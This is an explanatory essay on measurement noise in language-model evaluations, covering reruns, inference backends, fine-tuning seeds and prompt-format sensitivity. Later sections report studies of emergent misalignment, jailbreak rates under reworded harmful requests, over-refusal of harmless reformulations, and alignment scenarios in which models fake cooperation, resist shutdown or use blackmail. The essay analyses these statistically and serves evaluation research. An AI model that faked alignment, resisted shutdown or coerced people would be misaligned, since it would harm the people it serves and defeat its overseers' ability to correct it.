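A language model can give different answers to the same question, so its benchmark score can change without retraining. Running more seeds usually means training again in reinforcement learning research, but in language model research it more often means asking one trained model the same questions again. These two kinds of repeat measure different sources of variation, and readers often can't tell from an error bar which one the researchers ran.

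### Questions, answers and training runs

A score could have come out differently for three reasons. The test could have contained other questions of the same kind, the model could have sampled other answers, or training with another seed could have produced another model. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the effect of the questions from the effect of the sampled answers. If a model answers question *i* correctly with probability *p_i*, and *p̄* is the average of these probabilities, then the variance for one random question and one sampled answer is

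*p̄*(1 − *p̄*) = variance of *p_i* + average of *p_i*(1 − *p_i*)

The variance of *p_i* reflects differences in difficulty between questions, and the last term reflects randomness in the answers. Dividing by the number of questions gives the variance of the whole score, and the square root of that is its standard error.

If a model scores 30% on a 30-question test, the standard error of that score is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 30), which is 8.4 percentage points, or about two and a half questions.

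Rerunning the same 30 questions usually gives less variation than this. If the model always solved the same nine questions and never solved the other 21, every rerun would give exactly 30%. If it had an 80% chance on ten questions and a 5% chance on the other 20, it would still average 30%, and the reruns would have a standard deviation of 5.3 points. The choice of questions would contribute another 6.5 points, which nobody could see by rerunning the test. (The variances add up, so 5.3 and 6.5 combine to 8.4.)

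Wang accepts that variation between questions doesn't matter to someone who cares only about those particular questions, as with a driving test whose questions are public. But a claim that a model is good at mathematics covers more than the 30 problems in a test, so its error bar has to include the variation that comes from the choice of problems. The table shows what common error bars include.

| Error bar | Choice of questions | Sampled answers | Training run |
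|---|---|---|---|
| Standard error or bootstrap over questions, one answer each | Yes | Yes | No |
| Standard error over questions, many answers averaged for each | Yes | Mostly averaged out | No |
| Standard deviation of reruns on the same questions | No | Yes | No |
| Standard deviation across retrained models on the same questions | No | Yes | Yes |

Comparisons between two models are easier, because a question that is hard for one model tends to be hard for the other. Subtracting the scores question by question removes much of the variation in difficulty. Wang gives the example of two models that score around 50% on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. If a researcher treats their results as unrelated, the difference must reach about 11 points to be significant at the 5% level. Comparing them problem by problem lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging many answers to each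 problem lowers it to between 2 and 4. Across a large collection of model pairs, Wang found that sampled answers usually added more noise to a difference than the choice of questions did. Reruns are therefore more useful for comparing two models than for estimating one model's score.

### Re-evaluating reasoning models

The best-known study of reruns, *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025), examined models that write out long chains of reasoning before answering mathematics problems. Earlier papers had tested such models at temperatures from 0 to 0.7 and averaged scores over one to 64 attempts per problem.

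Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine models, six with 1.5 billion parameters and three with 7 billion, using 20 sampling seeds for each. Scores varied by up to 15 points on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition math problems, and by up to 13 points on AMC'23, which has 40. The researchers describe this variation as standard deviations of 5 to 15 points, but the upper figure must be a range, because independent answers to 30 fixed questions can't have a standard deviation above 9.1 points. It reaches that maximum when the model has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly.

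They then changed the settings one at a time and compared scores averaged over several seeds:

- Varying the temperature from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 moved scores by up to 15 points.
- Varying top-p moved them by up to 8. (Top-p limits the model to the most probable next words, just enough of them to reach a total probability of *p*.)
- Running the same model on five computing clusters with different hardware moved its AIME'24 score by up to 8 points for one model and 6 for another.

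Part of each swing is sampling noise that remains after averaging. An average of ten AIME'24 runs with a standard deviation of 6 points has a standard error of 1.9 points. With errors of that size, the best and worst of five clusters would typically differ by about 4 points by chance alone, and the best and worst of 11 top-p values by about 6. The 15-point effect of temperature is well above both, but the evidence for hardware and top-p effects is weaker than it looks from the headline figures.

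Finding the best temperature for each model before comparing models, as they recommend, can inflate the scores. By the same arithmetic, the best of 11 such averages would be about 3 points too high even if temperature had no effect. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the temperature on one set of problems and reporting the score on another.

Hochlehnert and colleagues also re-evaluated published models under one standard set-up, and the table shows five of them. R1-Distill is DeepSeek's model with 1.5 billion parameters, and other teams made the others by training it further with reinforcement learning. Each entry gives the average and standard deviation over ten runs, or three for MATH500, a set of 500 problems.

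| Benchmark | R1-Distill | Open-RS1 | STILL-3 | FastCuRL | DeepScaleR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME'24 | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 34.7 ± 5.5 | 36.3 ± 4.3 | 37.0 ± 6.6 |
| AIME'25 | 22.3 ± 5.2 | 21.3 ± 4.2 | 24.0 ± 6.4 | 27.0 ± 3.7 | 30.3 ± 4.3 |
| AMC'23 | 71.5 ± 3.9 | 75.0 ± 3.3 | 72.5 ± 5.4 | 78.8 ± 4.1 | 76.2 ± 4.6 |
| MATH500 | 84.9 ± 0.3 | 85.1 ± 0.8 | 86.6 ± 1.9 | 87.9 ± 1.2 | 87.8 ± 1.0 |

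The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10–15% on several benchmarks. Open-RS1 beat R1-Distill by 0.2 points on AIME'24 and scored lower than it on AIME'25. DeepScaleR beat R1-Distill by 8.3 points on AIME'24. With ten runs of each model, the standard error of that 8.3-point gap is 2.6 points, and a t-test gives p of about 0.005.

That test treats the 30 problems as fixed. For R1-Distill, the formula above gives a standard error of 8.3 points. Variation between runs accounts for 4.8 points, which leaves about 6.7 for the choice of problems, because variances add. Averaging ten runs reduces the 4.8 to 1.5 but doesn't change the 6.7. Some of the error from the choice of problems cancels when two models are tested on the same ones. DeepScaleR also led by 8 points on AIME'25, which has different problems, and this is better evidence that its lead doesn't depend on the choice of problems.

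Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that only DeepScaleR made robust gains over R1-Distill, but I think their own figures are also evidence of a gain for FastCuRL. The same t-test gives p of about 0.002 for its lead over R1-Distill on AIME'24 and 0.03 on AIME'25, and it scored higher than DeepScaleR on AMC'23. Their opening chart compares the improvements with the spread of single R1-Distill runs, and from this they judge that most methods did not significantly beat R1-Distill. That spread is appropriate for judging a score from one run, but it is too wide for averages of ten runs, which vary about a third as much.

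The study also measured each method from only one trained model. The ten runs of DeepScaleR sampled answers from the same checkpoint (one saved set of weights), so they don't test the recipe that produced it. The results support choosing the released DeepScaleR model over R1-Distill. They don't show that a team repeating DeepScaleR's training would get another model as good, or that the recipe behind Open-RS1 usually fails. The Open-RS developers also released two related models, which scored 31.3 and 29.7 on AIME'24, so bad luck alone looks unlikely to explain their results.

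Some gains in the re-evaluation were too large for this variation to matter much. OpenThinker, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on worked solutions from a stronger model, scored 30.5 on AIME'24, compared with 12.3 for the original Qwen model. A successor, OpenThinker2, scored 53.0 on AIME'24 and 41.0 on AIME'25, where the original Qwen model scored 7.3.

### Why temperature zero does not settle the answer

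Even at temperature zero, where the answer should always be the same, a model often answers the same question differently, particularly when it runs on a company's servers. In *ReasonBENCH*, Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) ran each configuration 30 times, mostly on commercial models. When they compared temperatures of 0, 0.35 and 0.7 on a subset of tasks, scores varied about as much at 0 as at 0.7, and in several cases more.

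Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of an addition can change its result. Suppose a machine keeps three digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But if it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. A graphics processor splits long sums into pieces, and how it splits them depends on the hardware, the software and how many requests it is handling together. A company's server groups requests from many customers, so their requests can change the order of the sums behind your answer. The company may also update its software or send requests to different machines, which can change the order too. The differences are tiny, but when two words are almost equally probable, they can change which one is more probable. Every later word depends on that one, so the rest of the answer can change too.

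A researcher who runs the model locally can control most of this variation. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran five open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters on a single graphics processor, at temperature zero and one request at a time, and repeated every configuration with 12 seeds. With most of the software they tested, the scores on mathematics, science and programming questions were identical all 12 times. With vLLM, a popular program for running models quickly, the scores sometimes varied, and one model's science score had a standard deviation of 2.6 points.

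Pape and colleagues mainly studied the effect of switching between such programs, called inference backends. They compared five backends with a reference implementation, Hugging Face's transformers library, keeping the weights, prompts and hardware the same. The largest gap was 16.6 percentage points, for DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter R1-Distill on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The model scored 78.5% with the reference and 61.9% with a backend called Ollama, which gave a different answer from the reference on 27% of the problems.

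That 16.6-point gap is extreme, and without Ollama it would have been 4.9. The median gap between the best and worst backend across the 20 combinations of model and benchmark was 3.3 points. Pape and colleagues trace the differences partly to rounding and partly to default settings that a user could correct, such as how a backend adjusts word probabilities before choosing a word. The order of the models matched the reference in 19 of 20 combinations of backend and benchmark. In the exception, two models swapped places on a science test, and the new leader was ahead by the equivalent of one question.

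The backend also affects safety results. On JailbreakBench, a collection of prompts designed to get harmful answers, the same R1-Distill model's vulnerability changed by 8.9 points between backends. If a developer and an outside tester use different software, their safety scores could easily differ by that much for that reason alone.

In *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect of Inference Backend*, Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison with three models of about a billion parameters on six benchmarks. At temperature zero, vLLM matched the reference for Llama and Gemma but differed by an average of 2.5 points for Qwen. LangChain, which calls the same model through an extra layer of software, differed by 4.9 points for Llama because it handled the prompt differently. They estimate that about 39% of the variance between backends at default settings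 would remain at temperature zero, and that the rest comes from sampling and from defaults that users can match. For example, vLLM stops an answer after 16 tokens (words or pieces of words) by default, while Ollama sets no limit.

If a score comes out the same 12 times, the reruns give no error bar, but the score is still uncertain. When a model gives two words nearly equal probability, a fixed set-up always picks the same one, and another reasonable set-up might pick the other. Sampling several answers at an ordinary temperature at least makes that variation visible.

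Reruns matter most when systems are close. In ReasonBENCH, the leading reasoning strategy on a question-answering test beat its nearest competitor in 77% of paired runs. If the scores are normally distributed, the two strategies' means differ by about one standard deviation. Detecting that difference reliably takes about 15 runs of each strategy, according to the sample-size formula for reinforcement learning.

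### Training seeds in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset. Developers use it to make models follow instructions or refuse harmful requests, and researchers use it to create misbehaving models to study. It takes far less compute than training from scratch, but many papers still report only one run.

In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned several models to reason in Greek and spent weeks building new datasets to raise the scores. Then they retrained one version of a 36-billion-parameter Qwen model twice more, changing only the seed. They used LoRA, which trains small additional matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. They tested each run on the same 1,000 questions at temperature zero.

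| Training seed | Average score | Logic score | Answers without the requested final line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% |

The scores ranged over 7.7 points, with a standard deviation of 4.4. Kirouane and Petrocheilos call this the noise floor, and every difference they had interpreted from single runs was smaller than the range. They put the sampling error of a 1,000-question test at ±3.4 points and conclude that the variation from training was about twice as large. If the ±3.4 is a 95% margin, as its size suggests, the standard error is 1.7 and the training standard deviation is about 2.5 times that.

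Three runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, and Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate a 95% interval for it of 2.3 to 27.7 points. Two runs agreed almost exactly, while the third did badly on logic and often left out the final line that the grading program looked for, so the scores don't look like a bell curve. Kirouane and Petrocheilos suggest that about one run in three fails this way, but one failure in three runs is compatible with a true rate from 1% to 90%. The noise floor of 4.4 points also comes from one model and one dataset, so there is no basis for subtracting it from other people's results.

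Other findings were consistent across the same seeds. All three models reasoned in Greek, which the original model never did, and their typical reasoning lengths ranged from 132 to 152 words, compared with about 1,000 for the original. Kirouane and Petrocheilos also compared training recipes across 15 separately trained models and found a 6.9-point difference in accuracy (p = 0.0008). This is smaller than the range across the three seeds, but an average over many trained models is much more reliable than one run.

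Training variation can be added to Wang's calculation. Let *s_Q*, *s_A* and *s_T* be the standard deviations that questions, sampled answers and training contribute to a single score. If the three are independent, the variance of an average over *m* trained models, each answering the same questions *k* times, is

*s_Q*² + *s_A*²/(*mk*) + *s_T*²/*m*

In the 30-question example, *s_Q* was 6.5 and *s_A* was 5.3. If we borrow 4.4 for *s_T*, purely as an illustration, running one model ten times gives a standard error of 8.0 points, and running ten trained models once each gives 6.8. In a comparison where *s_Q* cancels out, the standard errors for one side are 4.7 and 2.2 points. Both approaches use ten test runs, but rerunning one model never reduces the contribution of *s_T*.

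Small trends are especially easy to misread. For *HALDETECT*, an entry in a research competition, developers fine-tuned a model on 2,000 to 3,000 examples. With one seed, the error fell from 0.049 to 0.035 as the dataset grew, which looked like steady improvement from more data. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) reports that the trend disappeared with three new seeds at each of four dataset sizes, as the average error stayed between 0.040 and 0.041.

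### Biases and misalignment

Fine-tuning seeds also affect how a model behaves. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, measured 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate". They fine-tuned two models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, with three seeds each. On average, bias scores varied slightly more across seeds than scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but some biases were close to zero with one seed and much stronger with another.

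Itzhak and colleagues then tested whether averaging over seeds recovers a stable pattern. They compared the averages with the biases of the models' official fine-tuned versions and found correlations of 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. They conclude that the pattern is largely preserved, which seems generous because even a correlation of 0.59 accounts for only about a third of the variation between biases. Some of the mismatch may come from their smaller dataset and their training method, which used less compute, rather than from seeds.

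Their main conclusion has better support. They also fine-tuned each model on the other's dataset, again with three seeds. Models with the same original training had more similar biases than models with the same fine-tuning data, and the pattern recurred in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fine-tuned. Without multiple seeds, a difference between runs could have been mistaken for a difference between datasets. But each original model came from a single training run, which would cost far too much for most researchers to repeat.

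The most relevant case for alignment research is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad data, such as insecure code, makes it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Papers typically report how often this happens and compare the rates between datasets or defences. The reliability of those comparisons depends on how much the rate would change if someone repeated the same fine-tune.

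Published figures for that spread are hard to find. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) describes experiments repeated with three random seeds and reports the mean. Three runs help check that a result isn't a fluke, but the 95% confidence interval for their mean still extends about 2.5 standard deviations either way. If a rate had a standard deviation of 4 percentage points between runs, the margin would be about 10 points either way.

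In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice using different learning-rate schedules. They looked for pairs of runs in which one learned the bad advice at least as well as the other but stayed better aligned. The largest gap in alignment they found shrank steadily as they used more test questions. Much of the apparent difference between runs was therefore noise from small tests, and one commonly used set has only 24 questions. This result is mildly reassuring about training variation, though the study varied the schedule rather than the seed.

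*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that narrow fine-tuning produced misalignment, which a few good examples seemed to remove almost at once. That quick recovery depended on superficial features of the training data. After the researchers evened out these features without changing the meaning, the models again went through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. Running more seeds would not have exposed the problem, because every run would have used the same flawed data.

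A researcher comparing two misalignment rates would do best to retrain each version several times, test every resulting model on a few hundred questions, and report each model's rate separately. An average of 20% could mean that every run gives harmful answers a fifth of the time, or that one run in five is badly misaligned and the others are fine, which would call for different precautions.

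## Varying the prompt and the answer format

Rerunning or retraining a model shows how much its score varies on a fixed test. But the evaluator also has to choose how to lay out each question and what form the answer should take. The table shows one item in three layouts that differ only in separators, capitalization and option labels.

| Layout | Text that the model receives |
|---|---|
| 1 | Question: Which planet is closest to the Sun? (A) Venus (B) Mercury (C) Mars Answer: |
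| 2 | QUESTION: Which planet is closest to the Sun? (A) Venus (B) Mercury (C) Mars ANSWER: |
| 3 | Question - Which planet is closest to the Sun? [I] Venus [II] Mercury [III] Mars Answer - |

A person reads the same question whether the prompt ends in "Answer:" or "ANSWER:" and whether the options are labelled with letters or Roman numerals, but these changes can affect a language model's answer. The model calculates the probability of the next token from all the tokens before it, and in its training text "Answer:" and "ANSWER:" appeared in different kinds of document and came before different things. Relabelling the options also changes the token the model has to produce, for example from "B" to "II".

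Some labels are also more probable than others whatever the question. Suppose a program takes the most probable label as the model's answer, and Venus is labelled A and Mercury B. The model's knowledge might favour Mercury by 0.5 in log-probability, while its bias towards the letter A favours Venus by 0.8. The program then records Venus. If the labels are I and II instead, and the bias towards I is only 0.2, it records Mercury. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) describes methods that measure such biases by giving the model an empty question and then correct for them.

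The layout can also change how the model phrases an answer. If the correct option is "B. Mercury" and the model writes "Mercury", a grading program that accepts only "B" marks the answer wrong. Much of the disagreement about prompt sensitivity is over how often this happens.

### FormatSpread

Changing only the format of a prompt can greatly change a model's accuracy. Researchers used to leave prompt formats out of their papers because they assumed that formatting made little difference. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied the format on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, using Llama 2, Falcon and GPT-3.5 models. In one task, replacing the colons after "passage" and "answer" with spaces raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. In another, changing the labels "[I]" and "[II]" to "[A]" and "[B]" raised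 it from 36.0% to 61.4%, and in a third, changing capitals to lower case raised it from 61.4% to 71.4%. Sclar and colleagues picked these examples because the effects were large.

FormatSpread is a tool for finding the best and worst prompt formats for a task. It starts from a hand-written grammar that divides a format into descriptors (such as "Passage"), separators, spacing, capitalisation and label style. The descriptors stay fixed, and swapping any other part for a permitted alternative gives an equivalent format.

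Testing 320 formats on 1,000 questions each would take 320,000 evaluations, so FormatSpread uses Thompson sampling to concentrate on the promising formats. For each format, it keeps a probability distribution for the true accuracy. After *S* correct answers in *N* attempts, this is a Beta distribution with parameters *α* + *S* and *β* + *N* − *S*, where *α* and *β* represent expectations before testing. In each round, FormatSpread draws one value from every format's distribution, tests the format with the highest draw on a small batch of new questions, and updates that format's distribution. It uses half its evaluations to look for the best format and half to look for the worst. The spread is the difference between their accuracies. With 51,200 evaluations, Thompson sampling came within one point of the true spread, while dividing the evaluations equally among the formats came within four.

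With only ten random formats per task, the median spread between the best and worst formats was 7.5 percentage points. The largest spread was 76 points, for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. Some of this could be chance. If ten equally good formats each had about 50% accuracy on separate sets of 1,000 questions, the best and worst would typically differ by about 5 points. The formats here were tested on the same questions, which makes the chance difference smaller. Chance therefore can't explain much of the spread on the fifth of tasks where every Llama 2 set-up varied by at least 15 points.

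The spread also grows with the number of formats tested. Sclar and colleagues estimate that going from 10 formats to 20 would add at least 5 points to the spread on about 17% of tasks, so spreads measured with different numbers of formats aren't directly comparable.

Formatting could also change which model scored higher. In 14% of cases where one of the 13- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 models led the other by at least 2 points under one format, it trailed by at least 2 points under another. Both differences were statistically significant in 76% of these reversals.

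### Evaluating with many paraphrases

In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) varied the wording of the instructions, which FormatSpread leaves unchanged. They used GPT-3.5 to rewrite the instructions for 25 tasks and removed versions that a human checker judged incorrect. This left an average of 240 paraphrases per task for ten simple language tasks and 175 for 15 harder ones. They ranked the models under each paraphrase and measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's *W*, which is 1 if the rankings are identical and close to 0 if they have little in common. *W* ranged from 0.27 to 0.54 on the simple tasks and from 0.63 to 0.87 on the harder ones.

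On one of the harder tasks, the model T0pp ranked first of 11 under one paraphrase and ninth under another. Mizrahi and colleagues also found that 15 of the 25 tasks had at least one pair of paraphrases whose model rankings mostly disagreed. This is weaker evidence than *W*, because 175 paraphrases form over 15,000 pairs, and the rankings in the most extreme pair will disagree partly by chance.

Mizrahi and colleagues found that changing "excludes" to "lacks" in a prompt asking for a word without a given letter raised one model's accuracy from 19% to 81% but lowered another's from 54% to 12%. The task presumably has 26 questions, one per letter, since all the accuracies they list for it are multiples of 1/26. The changes would then amount to 16 and 11 questions.

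Mizrahi and colleagues propose testing each model with many paraphrases of a prompt and summarising the scores according to what the reader needs. The average suits a developer whose users will phrase their requests in many ways, while the maximum suits a company that will write one prompt and keep using it. On a rhyming task, Falcon-7B scored 74% with its best paraphrase but averaged only 17%. For products that need both high and dependable performance, they multiply the maximum by one minus the gap between the maximum and the average, which here gives 0.74 × (1 − 0.57), or 0.32.

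The highest score among several prompts is partly luck, as it is when picking the best temperature for a model, so Mizrahi and colleagues advise checking the chosen prompt on new questions. Another reason to check is that, in *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026), the best-scoring prompt often changed with the random seed when test sets were small.

### Is rigid grading to blame?

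Mizrahi and colleagues graded the harder tasks by exact string matching, which they concede is strict. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that mechanical grading causes much of the apparent sensitivity to prompts. They find it odd that changing the template would so easily affect models trained on instructions in many styles.

One study tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. For multiple-choice questions, the mechanical grading method compared the probabilities a model assigned to the options. The other method used Gemini 2.0 Flash as a judge, which was given the question, the correct answer and the model's response, and decided whether the response matched the correct answer in meaning. On ARC-Challenge, a science test, Gemma-2's accuracy under the mechanical method ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation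 of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. Random guessing among four options gives 25%, so the lowest score clearly did not reflect what the model knew.

Rankings became more stable as well. The table shows the average correlation between rankings under different templates, where 1 means identical order.

| Benchmark | Models ranked | Mechanical grading | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
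| ARC-Challenge | 4 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 4 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 4 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| MATH | 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

On MATH, the mechanical grader gave rankings as stable as the judge's, which supports their argument. This grader checks whether two expressions are mathematically equivalent, so it doesn't penalise a model for writing the answer differently.

On the multiple-choice tests, though, the comparison changes the answer format as well as the grading. The mechanical score came from the probabilities the model assigned to the options, while the judge read an answer the model had written out. Some of the improvement may come from letting the model answer in its own words.

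Human graders provide better evidence, because they can recognise a correct answer in any form. Hua and colleagues had people grade 50 questions from each benchmark, with one model's answers under all 12 templates. On ARC-Challenge, 86% of questions got the same verdict under every template, but on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, only 52% did. Hua and colleagues present these figures as evidence that templates have minimal effect. They also show that the template determined whether the answer was right on almost half of the GPQA questions. (On hard questions, this may partly mean that a model without a good answer picks an option for superficial reasons.)

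An average score can stay the same despite these changes, for example when a new template turns ten right answers into wrong ones and ten wrong answers into right ones. Sadrieh tested four models and found that a template was rarely the best or worst for every question. On average, 54% of the variability in performance on individual questions came from the particular combination of template and question. The choice of template therefore matters less for comparing average scores than for getting the right answer to a particular question.

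Sclar and colleagues' data suggest that rigid grading only partly explains why accuracy changes with prompt formatting. When a program required the output to begin with the exact answer, 24% of single formatting edits changed accuracy by at least 5 points. When the program instead chose the permitted answer that the model rated most probable, which rules out unreadable answers, 11% still did. Hua and colleagues would object that this method, too, can miss the answer the model would have written.

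Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals*, tested 30 characters as the separator between worked examples in a prompt, changing nothing else. MMLU scores varied by 18 to 29 points for three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. GPT-4o scored 79% with "@" and 33% with "?", though "?" alone accounts for more than half of the variance in its scores. On a simpler task of looking up words in a dictionary supplied in the prompt, better separators directed more of the model's attention to the entries it needed. A grading program can't cause that shift in attention, but the result doesn't show how much of the MMLU spread comes from it.

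To tell whether a difference between prompt templates comes from the model or the grading, researchers can keep the models' written answers and have people or a more flexible program regrade them without seeing the template. Any difference that remains came from the model. A language model judge can regrade many answers, but researchers need to check it too, since *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that rewording a judge's instructions can change how it ranks models.

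### What newer models do

Some recent models barely react to wording on a task that needs only a simple calculation. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered four models a choice between a sure number of tokens (play money) and a 50% chance of 20. They varied the sure amount from 5 to 15 to find where each model switched from the gamble to the sure payment. They then tried 37 rewordings with the same information and 31 versions with an extra sentence that should not have mattered, such as a statement that a financial adviser would review the answer.

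For each of GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6, the switching points for the closest 80% of versions were within 0.01 tokens of each other. For Claude Opus 5, they covered about 0.9 tokens. The paper's text calls Opus 5 more stable than the others, but its figures show the opposite. Opus 5 also varied when the prompt stayed the same, with a standard deviation of 0.31. If that figure describes the same estimated switching point, chance alone would spread the middle 80% of versions over about 0.8 tokens, so rewording may have had little effect on Opus 5 either. Showing all 11 amounts together instead of separately moved its switching point by 1.46 tokens, which is harder to explain by chance.

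Mikaelson and colleagues think newer models are more stable because they are more likely to calculate the expected value, which is 10 tokens whatever the wording of the gamble. That explanation gives no reason to expect stability on tasks without a formula. *AlienBench* (2026), a benchmark of how structurally novel a model's outputs are, compared a baseline prompt with five rewordings. GPT-6 Astra's average score ranged from 2.13 to 5.07 across the six wordings. Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher than Astra under four wordings and lower under two. Most pairs of wordings still ranked the full set of models more similarly than chance would predict.

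Rankings change most in the middle, as in Zhang's experiment with judge instructions. *MÖVE* (2026), a German benchmark for public-sector work, tested 15 models with three prompts and found that some moved by up to seven places in the overall ranking. The average correlation between the rankings (Kendall's τ) was 0.68, which means that switching prompts reversed the order of about 17 of the 105 pairs of models on average. The top and bottom groups stayed separate under all three prompts because the large moves happened among models with nearly equal scores.

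Changing the answer format can affect scores more than rewording the prompt. On *EduArt* (2026), a benchmark of art history questions, models that score above 94% on multiple choice can fall below 25% when they complete a text without options. Recognising a painter's name in a list is easier than recalling it, for people as well as models, so the two formats test different abilities, and a gap between them doesn't show that either score is unreliable.

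### Surface form in safety tests

Many safety benchmarks present each harmful request in a single English wording. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) prepared four reformulations of each of 370 such requests, meant to preserve the meaning. They gave all five versions to five models at temperature zero, and a Claude model judged the answers. The table shows the percentage of requests that produced harmful answers. The third column is the average of the five rates they report for each model.

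| Model | Original wording | Average of five versions | Worst single version | At least one version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6 | 8.8 | 13.5 | 16.8 |
| GPT-4o | 5.4 | 5.8 | 7.0 | 12.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1 | 13.9 | 15.1 | 20.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9 | 10.2 | 14.9 | 27.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9 | 15.7 | 20.0 | 25.1 |

No single reformulation was the most dangerous for every model. Only six of the 20 comparisons with the original wording were statistically significant, and in most of those the reformulation led to fewer harmful answers. But different requests got harmful answers in different versions, so the share of requests that got one at least once was well above the share for any one version.

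Zhou and colleagues conclude that the original wording underestimates harmful compliance. This is true of the last column, which estimates what a persistent user might get by trying several phrasings. That share can only grow as testers add versions. The average is more relevant to a typical request in a typical phrasing, and the original wording overestimated it for three of the five models. The choice of measure also affects the ranking, since Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than two other models on the original wording but worst of all in the last column.

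Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 the original requests five times to see whether random variation explained the new harmful answers. None of the 370 requests switched from safe to harmful on either model. They didn't run this check on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the largest gap. The check also can't rule out grading errors, because a judge may grade near-identical answers consistently but make new mistakes on answers to a different version of the request. If it wrongly marked 1% of safe answers as harmful, four extra versions could add almost 4 points to the share of requests that were safe in the original wording but harmful in another version (the last column). That share was 5.4% to 13.0%, so errors at that rate could account for much of the smallest effects but not of the largest.

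The judge agreed well with a human annotator, who labelled 185 answers without seeing its verdicts. Cohen's κ, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.86 for harmful content. It stayed above 0.8 for answers in each language, so the judge didn't seem to have more trouble with translated material. The study used only one annotator, so it doesn't measure how often people would disagree with each other.

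The judge found that one type of reformulation kept the original intent in 82% of cases, compared with 92–94% for the other three types. Leaving out the requests whose intent had changed lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's figure in the last column only from 27.8% to 25.9%. For 6–18% of requests in a separate set of 250 harmless ones, the models answered the original wording but refused at least one reformulation. Training a model to refuse more reformulations might therefore also make it refuse more legitimate questions.

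### Prompt specification curves

When a survey question has no correct answer, researchers can at least measure which of their choices affects the responses most. Crainic, Yee and Koh, in *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice*, a paper on the ICML 2026 programme, do this for language models that play the part of American voters. Their prompt specification curve analysis is a multiverse analysis of defensible prompts that also calculates how much of the variance goes with each choice. (A specification curve plots the results in order of size, with the choices behind each one underneath.)

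One study used a grid of 2,592 cells across six models and analysed 600 specifications on three questions from a 2024 election survey. The choices that varied included the model, persona, question framing, temperature and number of examples. Simulated Democrats and Republicans differed in the expected direction in 95% of specifications on two questions and 83% on the third. On gun control, framing explained 16% of the variance and the choice of model 6.5%. On the other two questions, the choice of model mattered most.

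People also answer differently when a pollster reframes a question, so a large framing effect isn't necessarily a fault in the model. It is more informative to compare the simulated voters with real ones. On the better-posed questions, the simulated gap between the parties was 1.7 to 2.2 times the real gap. A researcher could therefore trust the direction of the gap under most prompts but still badly overestimate its size.

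In text classification, the choice of model can matter more than the prompt. *Much Ado about Prompting* varied the formatting, framing and wording of instructions for labelling messages from economics experiments. When the task was to identify promises, most of the variation in accuracy came from the choice among four models.

### Written scenarios in alignment tests

Alignment researchers often give a model a written scenario. The model may read that its developer is about to retrain it, that someone plans to shut it down, or that it has access to a secret it could use for blackmail. Researchers then count how often it fakes cooperation, resists or makes a threat. Running one scenario hundreds of times makes the rate for that scenario more precise, but it doesn't show what the model would do if the emails came in another order or the company had a different name.

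If a model's behaviour reflects a general tendency, changes like these should not affect it. Adding "allow yourself to be shut down" is different because it changes the model's instructions. If resistance falls sharply after that sentence is added, a critic can argue that the original scenario was ambiguous and the model was only trying to finish its task. A defender of the test can reply that real instructions are often ambiguous too, and that the original rate is the relevant one for users who don't think to mention shutdown. Both sides can use the rates with and without the sentence, as long as the researchers don't average them. In Anthropic's results on suicide and self-harm conversations, a system prompt reversed the order of two models, which suggests how much standing instructions may matter.

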